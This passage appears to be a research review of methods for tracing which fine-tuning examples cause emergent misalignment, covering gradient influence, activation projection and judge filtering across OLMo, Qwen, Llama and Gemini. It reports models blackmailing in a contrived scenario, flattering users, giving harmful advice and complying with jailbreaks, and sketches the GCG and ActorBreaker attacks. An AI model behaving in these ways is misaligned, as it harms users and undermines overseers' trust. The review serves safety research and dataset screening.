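Paulo and colleagues used three of the datasets from Wang and colleagues in their main experiment. These contain wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. They trained on 5,900 of the 6,000 examples in each. Their main model was the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B. Before this training, more than 95% of its answers to the evaluation questions were aligned. After training on the bad career advice, about 45% were misaligned.

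They then ranked the career examples by gradient influence, using EK-FAC, and by the log-probabilities of the safety classifier WildGuard. For each ranking, they removed 20% of the data from the top or the bottom and retrained the model 12 times:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
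| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The two ends of the gradient ranking differed by about 15 percentage points, compared with about two for WildGuard's ranking. The gradient ranking also produced the larger gap on the other two datasets. Cosine similarity between gradients, which leaves out the Hessian, did almost as well as EK-FAC. Ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no predictive value, so the gradient scores were not simply detecting short texts.

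Removing the least influential examples changed the model about twice as much as removing the most influential ones, possibly because some low-ranked examples reduce misalignment. One such example recommends a free introductory course on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, to an engineer with 14 years of experience. This is poor advice but hardly malicious, and removing such examples leaves data that is more consistently harmful.

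Even with the best filter, about 40% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, because the 4,720 remaining examples were still bad advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well the scores rank harmful examples than of how well they would clean a dataset.

### How little bad advice is enough

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on small parts of the data. A random 5%, or 295 examples, misaligned the model slightly more than the full dataset did. Depending on which 5% they selected, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. Training on 1% had little effect at first, partly because the training run was so short. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% produced barely any.

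Examples with low influence scores can still misalign a model. Training on even the least influential 5% of the harmful-looking data left the model clearly more misaligned than before. In the half-good mixture, the lowest-ranked fifth caused no misalignment because it was almost entirely good advice. A developer who keeps only the lowest-scoring examples can get either result and cannot tell which from the scores alone.

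A dataset might contain a few potent examples, a few that counteract them, and a large middle group that is interchangeable, in which case the rankings would only distinguish the extremes. To test this, the researchers divided each ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each tenth. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Between these extremes, the rate fell from one tenth to the next in most cases, which suggests that the scores are informative across the whole range.

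WildGuard's ranking produced a similar gradation, usually with a smaller slope. Its probabilities therefore carry some information about an example's effect on training, even though removing the examples it ranked most harmful made no significant difference. Training on tenths is a more sensitive test because models trained on different tenths share no data, while a model trained without the top 20% and one trained without the bottom 20% have three-quarters of their data in common.

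Some of the effect may arise because the model learns less well to give bad career advice. Training on the least influential 20% also reduced misalignment on career questions, from about 95% to just under 80%. Low-influence examples may teach bad advice weakly in general, rather than teaching the model to give it only about careers.

### How fair the comparison was

Paulo and colleagues computed the gradient score from the misaligned model's answers to the evaluation questions, weighted by the scores of their grader, Qwen 3 32B. WildGuard lacked this information. The gradient score might therefore identify data that affects the answers to those questions, or that grader's scores, without identifying the data that matters more generally.

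Their checks suggest that this advantage was small. Gradient scores built from only 22 of the 44 questions gave very similar results. Scores built from one category of question, such as emergencies in the home, also predicted misalignment on other categories, such as questions about the model's worldview. Using the matching category helped only slightly. Qwen's grades correlated at about 0.9 with GPT-4.1-mini's, so a different grader would probably have led to similar conclusions.

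The choice of WildGuard, a single safety classifier, limits the comparison more. Unlike Rosser and Lee, the researchers did not ask a language model to predict which examples would cause broad misalignment. The result therefore shows that gradient influence beat one content classifier at ranking bad advice, but not how a stronger judge with better instructions would do.

The experiment did not include activation projection either. Kowal and colleagues found that methods using a trait direction often outperformed the ordinary influence function, but half the data in their datasets was good, so a method could do well by separating the good half from the bad. Scale is another limit, since the models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and the researchers trained only LoRA adapters.

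### Overconfidence as a partial explanation

Screening might not require gradients if a language-model judge could rate whatever makes an example potent. Paulo and colleagues had a judge rate five properties, of which overconfidence and clear wrongness predicted influence best, but only moderately. They suggest that the most important property may be one they did not rate, or a combination of several.

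The link with clear wrongness is somewhat surprising, because Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong datasets misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The two results are compatible, since Wang and colleagues compared whole datasets, while this result comes from comparing examples within a dataset, and the models also differed. But together they make it risky to tell a judge in advance that subtle errors are worse than obvious ones, or the reverse.

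The link with confidence appears in the examples that Paulo and colleagues print. Six of ten highly influential answers contain "solely", "exclusively" or "only", as in the advice to "focus solely" on HTML and CSS to become a DevOps engineer. None of the ten least influential answers contains any of these words, but six contain the hedging words "might", "could" or "consider", which appear in none of the ten highly influential ones. Twenty answers are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is consistent with the judge's ratings.

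Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the same kind of pattern in individual tokens. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice, and gave each of 409,330 response tokens the score

s = log p(token after fine-tuning) − log p(token before fine-tuning).

A high score means that fine-tuning made the token much more likely. For a small update, the change in the token's log-probability equals the dot product of the update with the gradient of that log-probability. The score is therefore closely related to gradient influence, but computing it requires only running the model before and after training. It measures which tokens the model learned to produce and does not directly identify those that caused the misalignment.

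The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. Within the top 1%, medical vocabulary accounted for 0.44% of the total score, although it made up 2.9% of all response tokens. Words that tend to express certainty or reassurance, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", accounted for 12.9% of the score but made up 5.3% of the tokens.

These words might score highly only because the original model did not expect them, since an unlikely token has more room to become likely. Masud and Parvez therefore compared tokens that were about equally predictable before fine-tuning. In Llama, confident words were still overrepresented among the highest scores, typically by a factor of 1.86. In Qwen, the factor fell to 1.10, so predictability explained most of the pattern in that model. The word list is also crude, since it includes common words such as "no", "all" and "should", which do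 not always express confidence.

They then tested whether the high-scoring tokens mattered by training smaller models on the same texts while leaving some tokens out of the loss. The omitted tokens stayed in the text, so the model still read them, but it was not trained to produce them:

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama-3.2-1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
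| Loss on all response tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% left out of the loss | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% left out of the loss | 0.4% | 0.1% |

This is a much larger reduction than Paulo and colleagues achieved by removing whole examples, but the intervention was also much stronger. The original model often gave the highest-scoring tokens a low probability, so their loss was large. Leaving them out therefore removed more of the training signal than leaving out the same number of random tokens. The resulting Llama model was also worse at predicting unseen bad advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 compared with 6.3 after full training (lower is better). It may have avoided misalignment partly because it learned less of the bad advice.

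The test does not isolate confidence, either. Confident words made up about 5% of the tokens, so most of the omitted 40% must have been other words. A better test would compare the effect of omitting only the confident words with that of omitting other, equally surprising words. Masud and Parvez used only one training run per condition, although the effect was similar in both model families. Their results are stronger evidence that the harmful training signal is concentrated in some tokens than that confident phrasing causes misalignment.

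### Using one model's scores on another

Paulo and colleagues repeated their gradient experiments on ten Qwen and Llama models, all of which became misaligned. For every model, removing the data ranked most influential left it less misaligned than removing the data ranked least influential. For most models, this gap was larger than the one WildGuard produced. The rankings differed between models. On the automotive advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education data, some correlations were negative, whereas rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

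Low correlations could mean that different examples harm different models, or that the scores are inaccurate in different ways. Retraining gives some support to the first explanation. For OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, filtering a model's data generally worked best with that model's own scores. If the same examples harmed every model and one model's scores were more accurate, those scores should have worked best for all three.

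Scores from other models were still somewhat useful, but the researchers found no clear rule for choosing a substitute. A model from the same family was not reliably better than one from another family. Transfer also depended on direction. When one Qwen model's scores worked well for a second, the second model's scores did not necessarily work as well for the first.

Reddy and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between Mistral and Qwen in their insecure-code test. They suggest that the link between narrow bad data and broad misalignment may be more model-specific than the effect of data that generally weakens safety training. If so, a small model might be an adequate substitute in some screening tasks but not in finding the causes of emergent misalignment.

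Results from ordinary training are more encouraging about using small models as substitutes for large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally rose and fell with those of a 760-million-parameter model, though the smaller model used 175 times less compute. An even smaller model was less reliable on two question-answering tests. In an experiment on image classifiers, models up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest gave influence scores at most 10% worse at predicting the largest model's losses.

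This is consistent with the results on bad advice, because the tasks are different. Khaddaj and colleagues trained similar models from scratch and measured how whole datasets affected their losses. The Qwen, Llama and OLMo models had gone through different pretraining and post-training before they were trained on bad advice. The same example can therefore affect them differently, for instance if one already tends to give overconfident answers and another does not.

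### When the same harmful content has different effects

The format of an example can also affect how much it misaligns a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues kept the content of several datasets but changed its format. For example, they turned a false answer about who can donate blood into a coding task whose solution contained the same false rule. Changing the format alone reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A judge that scores only the harmfulness of the content would have no basis for ranking the two versions differently.

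Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects with four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, writing critiques and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. An example's influence therefore depends on the questions used to measure misalignment. In the bad-advice experiments, the training data gave advice and many test questions asked for it, so the rankings might not hold for a model used mainly to summarise documents.

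Activation projection has a related problem, because the direction that represents misalignment can depend on the data. Li and colleagues extracted directions from versions of OLMo that had become misaligned in different ways. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model's activations made that model more misaligned. A direction taken from one misaligned model may therefore be poor at identifying harmful examples in another dataset.

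### High activations without misalignment

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) challenge activation scores more directly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used sparse features to find misaligned personas in four open models. Adding one such feature to Gemma 3 27B's activations made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

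The researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features on average. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. For three features, they took high-ranking documents, used language models to score them for quality and misaligned content, and wrote a user prompt to match each one. They then used GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of training data. For the first, it removed advertisements and other web clutter but kept the human-written content and tone. For the second, it wrote a new prompt and response, using each document only as inspiration.

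They also ran both procedures on random documents. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, high activation | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written, random | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Model-written from high-activation documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Model-written from random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |

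The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The result was not clearly different for documents with high activations, which had been chosen for their similarity to a misaligned persona. The model-written examples produced more misalignment, and those based on high-activation documents produced more than those based on random ones. Across the two Gemma models and two learning rates, starting from high-activation documents multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by 2.32 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). The features had therefore identified relevant content, but that content was not enough by itself to reliably misalign the model.

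Activating a feature when a model reads text is also different from strengthening it through training. Vetter and colleagues trained models on the raw documents that most strongly activated each of 23 features, and the targeted feature became more active in 21 cases. But fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce coherent misaligned answers. They suggest that fine-tuning on model-written responses may attach an existing persona to the assistant. A web page about a villain can describe a persona without teaching the assistant to adopt it.

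The experiment cannot separate the effect of the response format from that of model-written phrasing. Incoherence also complicates the results, because incoherent answers do not count as misaligned. Lower learning rates generally caused less incoherence, but at the lowest rate even the model-written examples gave only 2.08% misaligned answers, too few for those runs to be conclusive. Each condition also used only one random seed and eight test questions.

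Even so, the results suggest that activation scores can have low precision at finding examples that misalign a model. A high score may come from a villain in a story or a victim's account of abuse, and removing such texts could discard harmless data. Vetter and colleagues did not measure the effect of each document, so precision can't be calculated from their results. It should be lowest in datasets that mix assistant responses with fiction, role-play and web text. Projection difference might avoid some false alarms, but Vetter and colleagues tested only average activations.

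## Removal experiments on real post-training datasets

In the experiments described so far, researchers either knew which examples were bad or trained on data that all looked bad. Developers who post-train a model on hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples usually don't know which ones are bad, so they can only judge a screen by removing the examples it flags and retraining. Three studies did this on public datasets with no planted examples, and screening improved the model in all three. An activation score did best in two studies and a gradient score in the third.

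### Harmful requests with a word limit

Goodfire tested the published versions of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after DPO. Both always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the pre-DPO version still always refused, but the post-DPO version complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The change was larger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

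To measure the behaviour more widely, the researchers took 120 requests of this form from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini grade them. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs separately by similarity to the behaviour vector (which they call a probe), by GPT-5-mini's toxicity scores, and by a version of LESS adapted to DPO. For each ranking, they removed up to 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the same starting point.

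Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, compared with training on all the data. The judge and LESS produced smaller reductions, but both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. The probe's advantage therefore came from pairs further down the ranking, and a developer willing to remove only a few thousand pairs would have had no reason to prefer it.

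The probe and LESS were compared on fairly equal terms, because both used the same 150 prompts to define the behaviour. For LESS, the researchers paired each prompt with a harmful response as the preferred one and a harmless response as the rejected one. GPT-5-mini both judged the data and graded the retrained models. If anything, this overlap should have favoured the judge, so it doesn't explain why the probe did better.

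Goodfire also tried two stronger changes to the data:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs that involve four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Goodfire takes the swapping result as a sign that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping would probably work better than removal even if the original labels were defensible, because it trains the model to refuse, while removal only stops the model from learning to comply. Which response is better is also a matter of taste for some of the top pairs, such as one with a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

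The source models are the 20 language models that wrote the responses in the dataset. For each ranking, the researchers identified the four models with the largest share of their accepted responses in the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four. The best result came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour differences separately and keeps the highest similarity.

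This is much less targeted than removing 30,000 pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would remove about 37% of the dataset, or 140,000 pairs. Each ranking also picked out a different set of four models, which makes it harder to tell which models are responsible. Still, the approach could be useful to a developer willing to generate replacement data with other models.

None of these changes did much damage to the model's other abilities. Removing the 30,000 pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, and removing the four source models did not significantly affect mathematics. Swapping labels made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both removing and swapping pairs made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of training a model to refuse harmful ones.

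### Filtering compared with changing the reward

A later Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), found a similar problem in Dolci, a newer set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to train Olmo 3. DPO on Dolci improved the general abilities of Llama and Olmo models but made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

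In some of the responsible pairs, the preferred response goes along with a fictional framing. In one example from Goodfire's companion article, *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics, whose task is to find a dealer who can supply a particular substance in discreet packaging. In a later account of the study, Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the problem to individual pairs in its dataset.

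Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering out such pairs with reward shaping, which keeps the data but changes what training rewards. If r(x, y) is the reward for a response y to a prompt x, and s(x, y) measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted behaviour, the new reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y).

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The score s can be a projection onto a trait direction, so the same score could either filter the data or shape the reward.

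Reward shaping did best, and was the only method that fairly consistently made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. According to the researchers, this is because filtering can only stop a model from learning to comply, whereas reward shaping with a large enough λ can make it refuse more often than it did before DPO. *Predictive Data Debugging* presents training on a cleaned dataset as a way to improve both safety and performance, but its results support this better for reward shaping than for filtering.

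Filtering the data for one stage of training also can't undo what the model learned in an earlier stage. Dolci contains a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and DPO made the model more willing to write these stories. Bhalla and colleagues removed the relevant pairs with a keyword filter, but training on the remaining pairs still made the model somewhat more willing to write them. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. They suggest that other pairs in the DPO data may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

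Unwanted traits can also appear in only a few contexts. After DPO on Dolci, a Llama model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its scores on general sycophancy tests had barely changed. The best intervention reduced the flattery on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. A screen for general sycophancy might have flagged little of this data, and a developer who tested only for general sycophancy would have missed the flattery.

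### Jailbreaks after training on Tulu 3

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make models easier to jailbreak, and Reddy and colleagues tried to prevent this by filtering the Tulu 3 dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers and called the rest SafeTulu. They trained each model with three seeds on SafeTulu, on all of Tulu 3, and on versions from which other methods had removed 20%.

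They attacked the trained models in two ways. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds 20 exclamation marks to the end of a harmful request, then uses the model's gradients to replace them, step by step, with text that makes the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker starts a conversation with innocent questions about people, organisations or objects connected to the harmful subject, moves towards the harmful request over several turns, and rewords questions that the model refuses.

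These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | He et al. | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| GCG | Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| GCG | Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| GCG | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| ActorBreaker | Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
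| ActorBreaker | Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| ActorBreaker | Olmo 2 1B | 47.0 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| ActorBreaker | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate in every row. Reddy and colleagues describe the reduction in GCG's success as "up to 22%", which is a relative figure. Qwen's rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of its original 47.7%. The relative reductions were 20% for the small Llama model, 14% for Olmo and 40% for the larger Llama model. But the larger Llama model's rate started at only 11.7%, and removing data at random lowered it to 9.7%.

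The gains against ActorBreaker were smaller, 3 to 7 percentage points over training on all the data. Some of these differences are uncertain, since the standard error for Qwen trained on all the data was 4.4 points. All four models improved, which is more convincing than any single result, though they all trained on the same filtered dataset.

Using gradients was not enough to make a filter effective. The "He et al." column shows a gradient filter, proposed in 2024, that scores each example by its similarity to the average gradient of unsafe answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient of safe answers to the same prompts. This filter did little better than the judge, and on Olmo it did slightly worse than random removal. SafeTulu's filter differed in several ways, including its use of clusters of unsafe answers instead of one average, and the experiment doesn't show which difference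 mattered.

The models did not become safer simply by refusing more requests. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusal rates ranged from 3.8 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher than after training on all the data. On six tests of general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, coding and medicine, no model lost more than about one percentage point. Qwen's scores rose, but some of this was probably luck. For example, its instruction-following score rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing data at random raised it almost as much, to 45.2%.

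These results all measure resistance to jailbreaks, not a character trait. A model that gives in to a clever attack may otherwise be honest and well-meaning, and one that resists could still be sycophantic or malicious. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for specific behaviours such as sycophancy. SafeTulu is therefore good evidence that gradients can find data that weakens a model's safety training, but it doesn't show that the same filter would prevent emergent misalignment.

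### Where the judge ran out of harmful data

The judge's poor results on Tulu 3 depend partly on how much data the researchers removed. They repeated the GCG attack on the small Llama model with other removal sizes:

| Share removed | Attack success, judge filter | Attack success, gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
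| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

With 5% or 10% of the data removed, the two filters differed by only 1.3 percentage points, about the size of the standard errors. At 20%, the gradient filter did much better than the judge. Comparing them at 20% exaggerates the gradient filter's advantage, but its best result was also clearly better than the judge's best. At 40%, even the gradient filter did no better than no filtering.

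Reddy and colleagues suggest that beyond 10% the judge starts to remove harmless-looking data that supports safety. A simpler explanation may be that the judge's ties were broken at random. If few examples scored above 0, most further removal was random. This fits the result at 20%, where removal by the judge gave 39.0% and random removal gave 40.0%.

Losing useful refusals is a less likely explanation for the judge's deficit, because the gradient filter removed more of the refusal-heavy WildJailbreak subset than the judge did (39.4% compared with 32.8%).

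### Keeping the safest 5% of OASST1

Kowal and colleagues removed far more data. They trained a Qwen2 base model with 7 billion parameters on the English part of OASST1 (OpenAssistant Conversations), a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations written by people. About 2–3% of the collection is toxic. The researchers chose Qwen2 because the newer Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well before any fine-tuning, which would have left little to measure.

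They ranked the data by how much each example should contribute to the evil trait and trained on only the safest part. Plain projection gave the best result:

| Training data | Instruction following | Evil score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All of the English data | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% by plain projection | 67 | 0.8 |

The model trained on 5% of the data followed instructions as well as the one trained on all of it, and its evil score rose about one-sixth as much. The absolute effect was small, because training on the full dataset raised the score by only 1.8 points out of 100.

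It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the ranking. One pass through 5% of the data is a much shorter training run, and Kowal and colleagues do not mention a control trained on a random 5%. If a random 5% also gave scores near 67 and 0.8, the result would show only that this model needs few examples to learn to follow instructions.

Plain projection's many false alarms also matter less when the developer keeps only 5% of the data. The developer is discarding the other 95% anyway, so the remaining examples only need to be safe and useful. A developer who needed most of the data would lose useful examples to the false alarms. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function have no clear advantage when so little data is kept. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the influence function on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the error bars, and did better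 when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data.

### Why different methods won

Goodfire's judge, GPT-5-mini, was stronger than Qwen 3 8B, the judge in the Tulu 3 study. GPT-5-mini's toxicity differences could also take 201 values, compared with six for Qwen 3 8B's scores. Goodfire's task was easier too, because many of the responsible pairs in OLMo 2's data contained openly crude or harmful text. It's therefore unsurprising that Goodfire's judge produced a useful filter, while the Tulu 3 judge did little better than random removal on most of the models.

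Both judges did better relative to the other methods when the researchers removed little data. This may be because the examples left after the openly harmful ones are gone all look equally harmless to a judge, while gradients and activations can still distinguish between them. That would not explain why LESS also beat the probe at Goodfire's smallest removal size, so how well a method does at different removal sizes must depend on more than whether it reads the text.

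The winning methods also screened for something close to what the final test measured. Goodfire built its probe from harmful requests with formatting instructions, then measured how often the retrained models complied with such requests. Kowal and colleagues used a direction for evil and then measured evil. Reddy and colleagues compared training examples to unsafe answers, the kind a jailbreak tries to produce, but asked their judge whether a text was suitable for a general audience. They did not ask a judge which examples would make a model easier to jailbreak.

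This can't be the whole explanation, because Goodfire gave LESS the same 150 prompts as the probe and also tried a judge prompt that described the formatting instructions. The gradients LESS used may have reflected the model less accurately, since they came from a LoRA adapter trained on a random 5% of the preference data, while the probe used the activations of the SFT model that DPO would start from. Goodfire did not test this explanation.

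Only the OLMo 2 study compared all three kinds of score. Reddy and colleagues discuss the compliance direction in *DataShield*, which Zhang and colleagues designed for much the same problem, but did not test activation projection. The SafeTulu experiment therefore can't show that gradients are better than activations for this kind of data. Kowal and colleagues did not report results for a judge on OASST1, so that experiment can't show that projection is better than having a judge read the text.

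The researchers' interests also matter, because Goodfire and DatologyAI each work on the kind of method that won their own comparison. Aranguri works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and Xiao took part through a mentoring programme. *Predictive Data Debugging* promotes Silico, a Goodfire product that includes its methods for analysing and reshaping training data. Reddy and colleagues work at DatologyAI, which curates training data, and their gradient filter is a tool for doing so.

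Such interests can affect how much effort goes into each method, though they don't make the results wrong. Goodfire tested eleven layers before choosing one for its probe, but kept the settings that LESS's developers had used for SFT. The Tulu 3 study's main comparison removed 20% of the data, which was the best amount for the gradient filter on the small Llama model but too much for the judge. But Pratyush Maini, who helped create the judge's rubric, co-wrote the study, so the team knew this baseline well.

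The OASST1 result is less open to this concern. FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, had developed Concept Influence, but a much simpler method performed better. In their summary of the paper, Kowal and colleagues recommend projections when the training data resembles the situations the developer will test the model in. OASST1 fits that advice, since both the training data and the tests consisted of ordinary conversations with an assistant.

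## Fine-tuning sets where removing flagged data rarely beat removing data at random

Filtering worked on OLMo 2's preference data and on Tulu 3, but similar filters have failed on other ordinary post-training data. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported that removing the examples most likely to cause a behaviour usually worked no better than removing the same number at random. A month earlier, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda described a related failure with Gemini in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. Removing certain prompts from the training data did not eliminate two unwanted traits, but keeping the prompts and changing the responses did.

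### Seven behaviours of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee started from the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint taken after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on mathematics, code, instruction following and reasoning. To save compute, they trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the SFT data with the same mix of categories. They picked seven behaviours that became more common after this training: using formatting such as bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

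For each behaviour, the researchers ranked all the documents in four ways: by a language-model judge's scores, by a linear probe, by how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations, and by EK-FAC influence estimates. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of documents, and later the top 25%, and retrained the model from the same starting point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

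Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced, and the judge and the probe reduced it most. For the other six, the filters generally did no better than random removal. In one longer test, Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the documents that the judge had flagged for presenting both sides. This made the behaviour less common, but random removal did so just as fast.

The most surprising failure was that the retrained models told users "your feelings are valid" as often as before. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 300 (1.2%) contain the word "feeling", so a filter that removes 2,500 documents could remove all of them. Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 300 each filter caught, and they had told the judge to ignore a document's subject. Deleting all 300 with a keyword search would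 test more directly whether models still use the phrase when the training data has no examples of it.

One apparent exception probably came from a failed training run. The model retrained without the probe's top documents for ethical frameworks cited such frameworks much less, but it also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, which suggests that the training had failed to turn it into an assistant. If the other behaviours had not been measured, this filter would have looked like the best in the study.

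### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-trained model on only the coding problems in the dataset. All the behaviours except refusal still became more common, although bold text and validating feelings were less prominent than after training on the full sample. Training on only the reasoning and science problems gave similar results. Both experiments removed all the ordinary conversations, which is much more data than any of the filters removed. Even a perfect ranking could therefore have failed to eliminate most of these behaviours if the coding problems remained.

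The results for refusal were different. The model began to refuse harmful requests when the researchers supplemented the coding data with the documents that the judge and the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. So these documents can teach a model to refuse, and the rest of the data is apparently no substitute for them.

Changing the data did not always work either. The researchers deleted every pair of asterisks, the code for bold text, from the training documents, and the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. This result is not settled, because an informal replication attempt found that bold use fell after the bold was removed from a different selection of the data.

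The low-cost training run makes all of these results harder to interpret. Only 49% of its answers were usable responses from an assistant, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published OLMo 3. A filter that makes the model a slightly worse assistant can therefore lower the model's score for almost any behaviour. The tests were also too small to detect modest effects. If each answer counted as either showing the behaviour or not, two models could differ by up to 14 percentage points through sampling error alone. Paulo and colleagues needed 12 models per condition to detect differences of about five points.

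### Traits that Gemini inherits from its teacher

An earlier post from the same team, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, gave Engels and Nanda a reason to look at SFT data. The team had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and SFT together, and that little came from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Much SFT data consists of responses written by another model, called the teacher, and the model in training can inherit the teacher's traits.

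They studied three traits. Gemini expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. It also blackmailed someone in a highly contrived scenario.

To find the source of these traits, they took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to them. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still blackmailed and doubted the date. With the original OLMo responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, it largely did not. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused the difference. Training on responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 supported this, because the trained models' scores tended to rise and fall with their teachers'. Negative emotion, however, declined when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's,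 and it hardly depended on the teacher.

The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered. For date confusion, they selected 734 prompts where Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected 540 where either response involved role-play. They used one teacher's responses for the selected prompts and the other's for the rest, or dropped the selected prompts altogether:

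| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Gemini's responses | Yes |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Yes |
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Yes |
| Dropped | OLMo's responses | No |

Gemini's responses to 5–7% of the prompts were therefore enough to produce the trait, and replacing those responses removed it. But dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. If the researchers had only tested dropping them, they would have concluded they had picked the wrong examples.

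Blackmail was particularly easy to transfer. It increased even when Gemini's responses were used for just 89 prompts and OLMo's responses made up the other 99% of the data. The 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or OLMo had refused each of them. Engels and Nanda suspect that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that many kinds of training data teach this readiness. The blackmail scenario is also role-play, so the result may tell us less about how Gemini would behave in a real office.

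### Seven explanations for failed filtering

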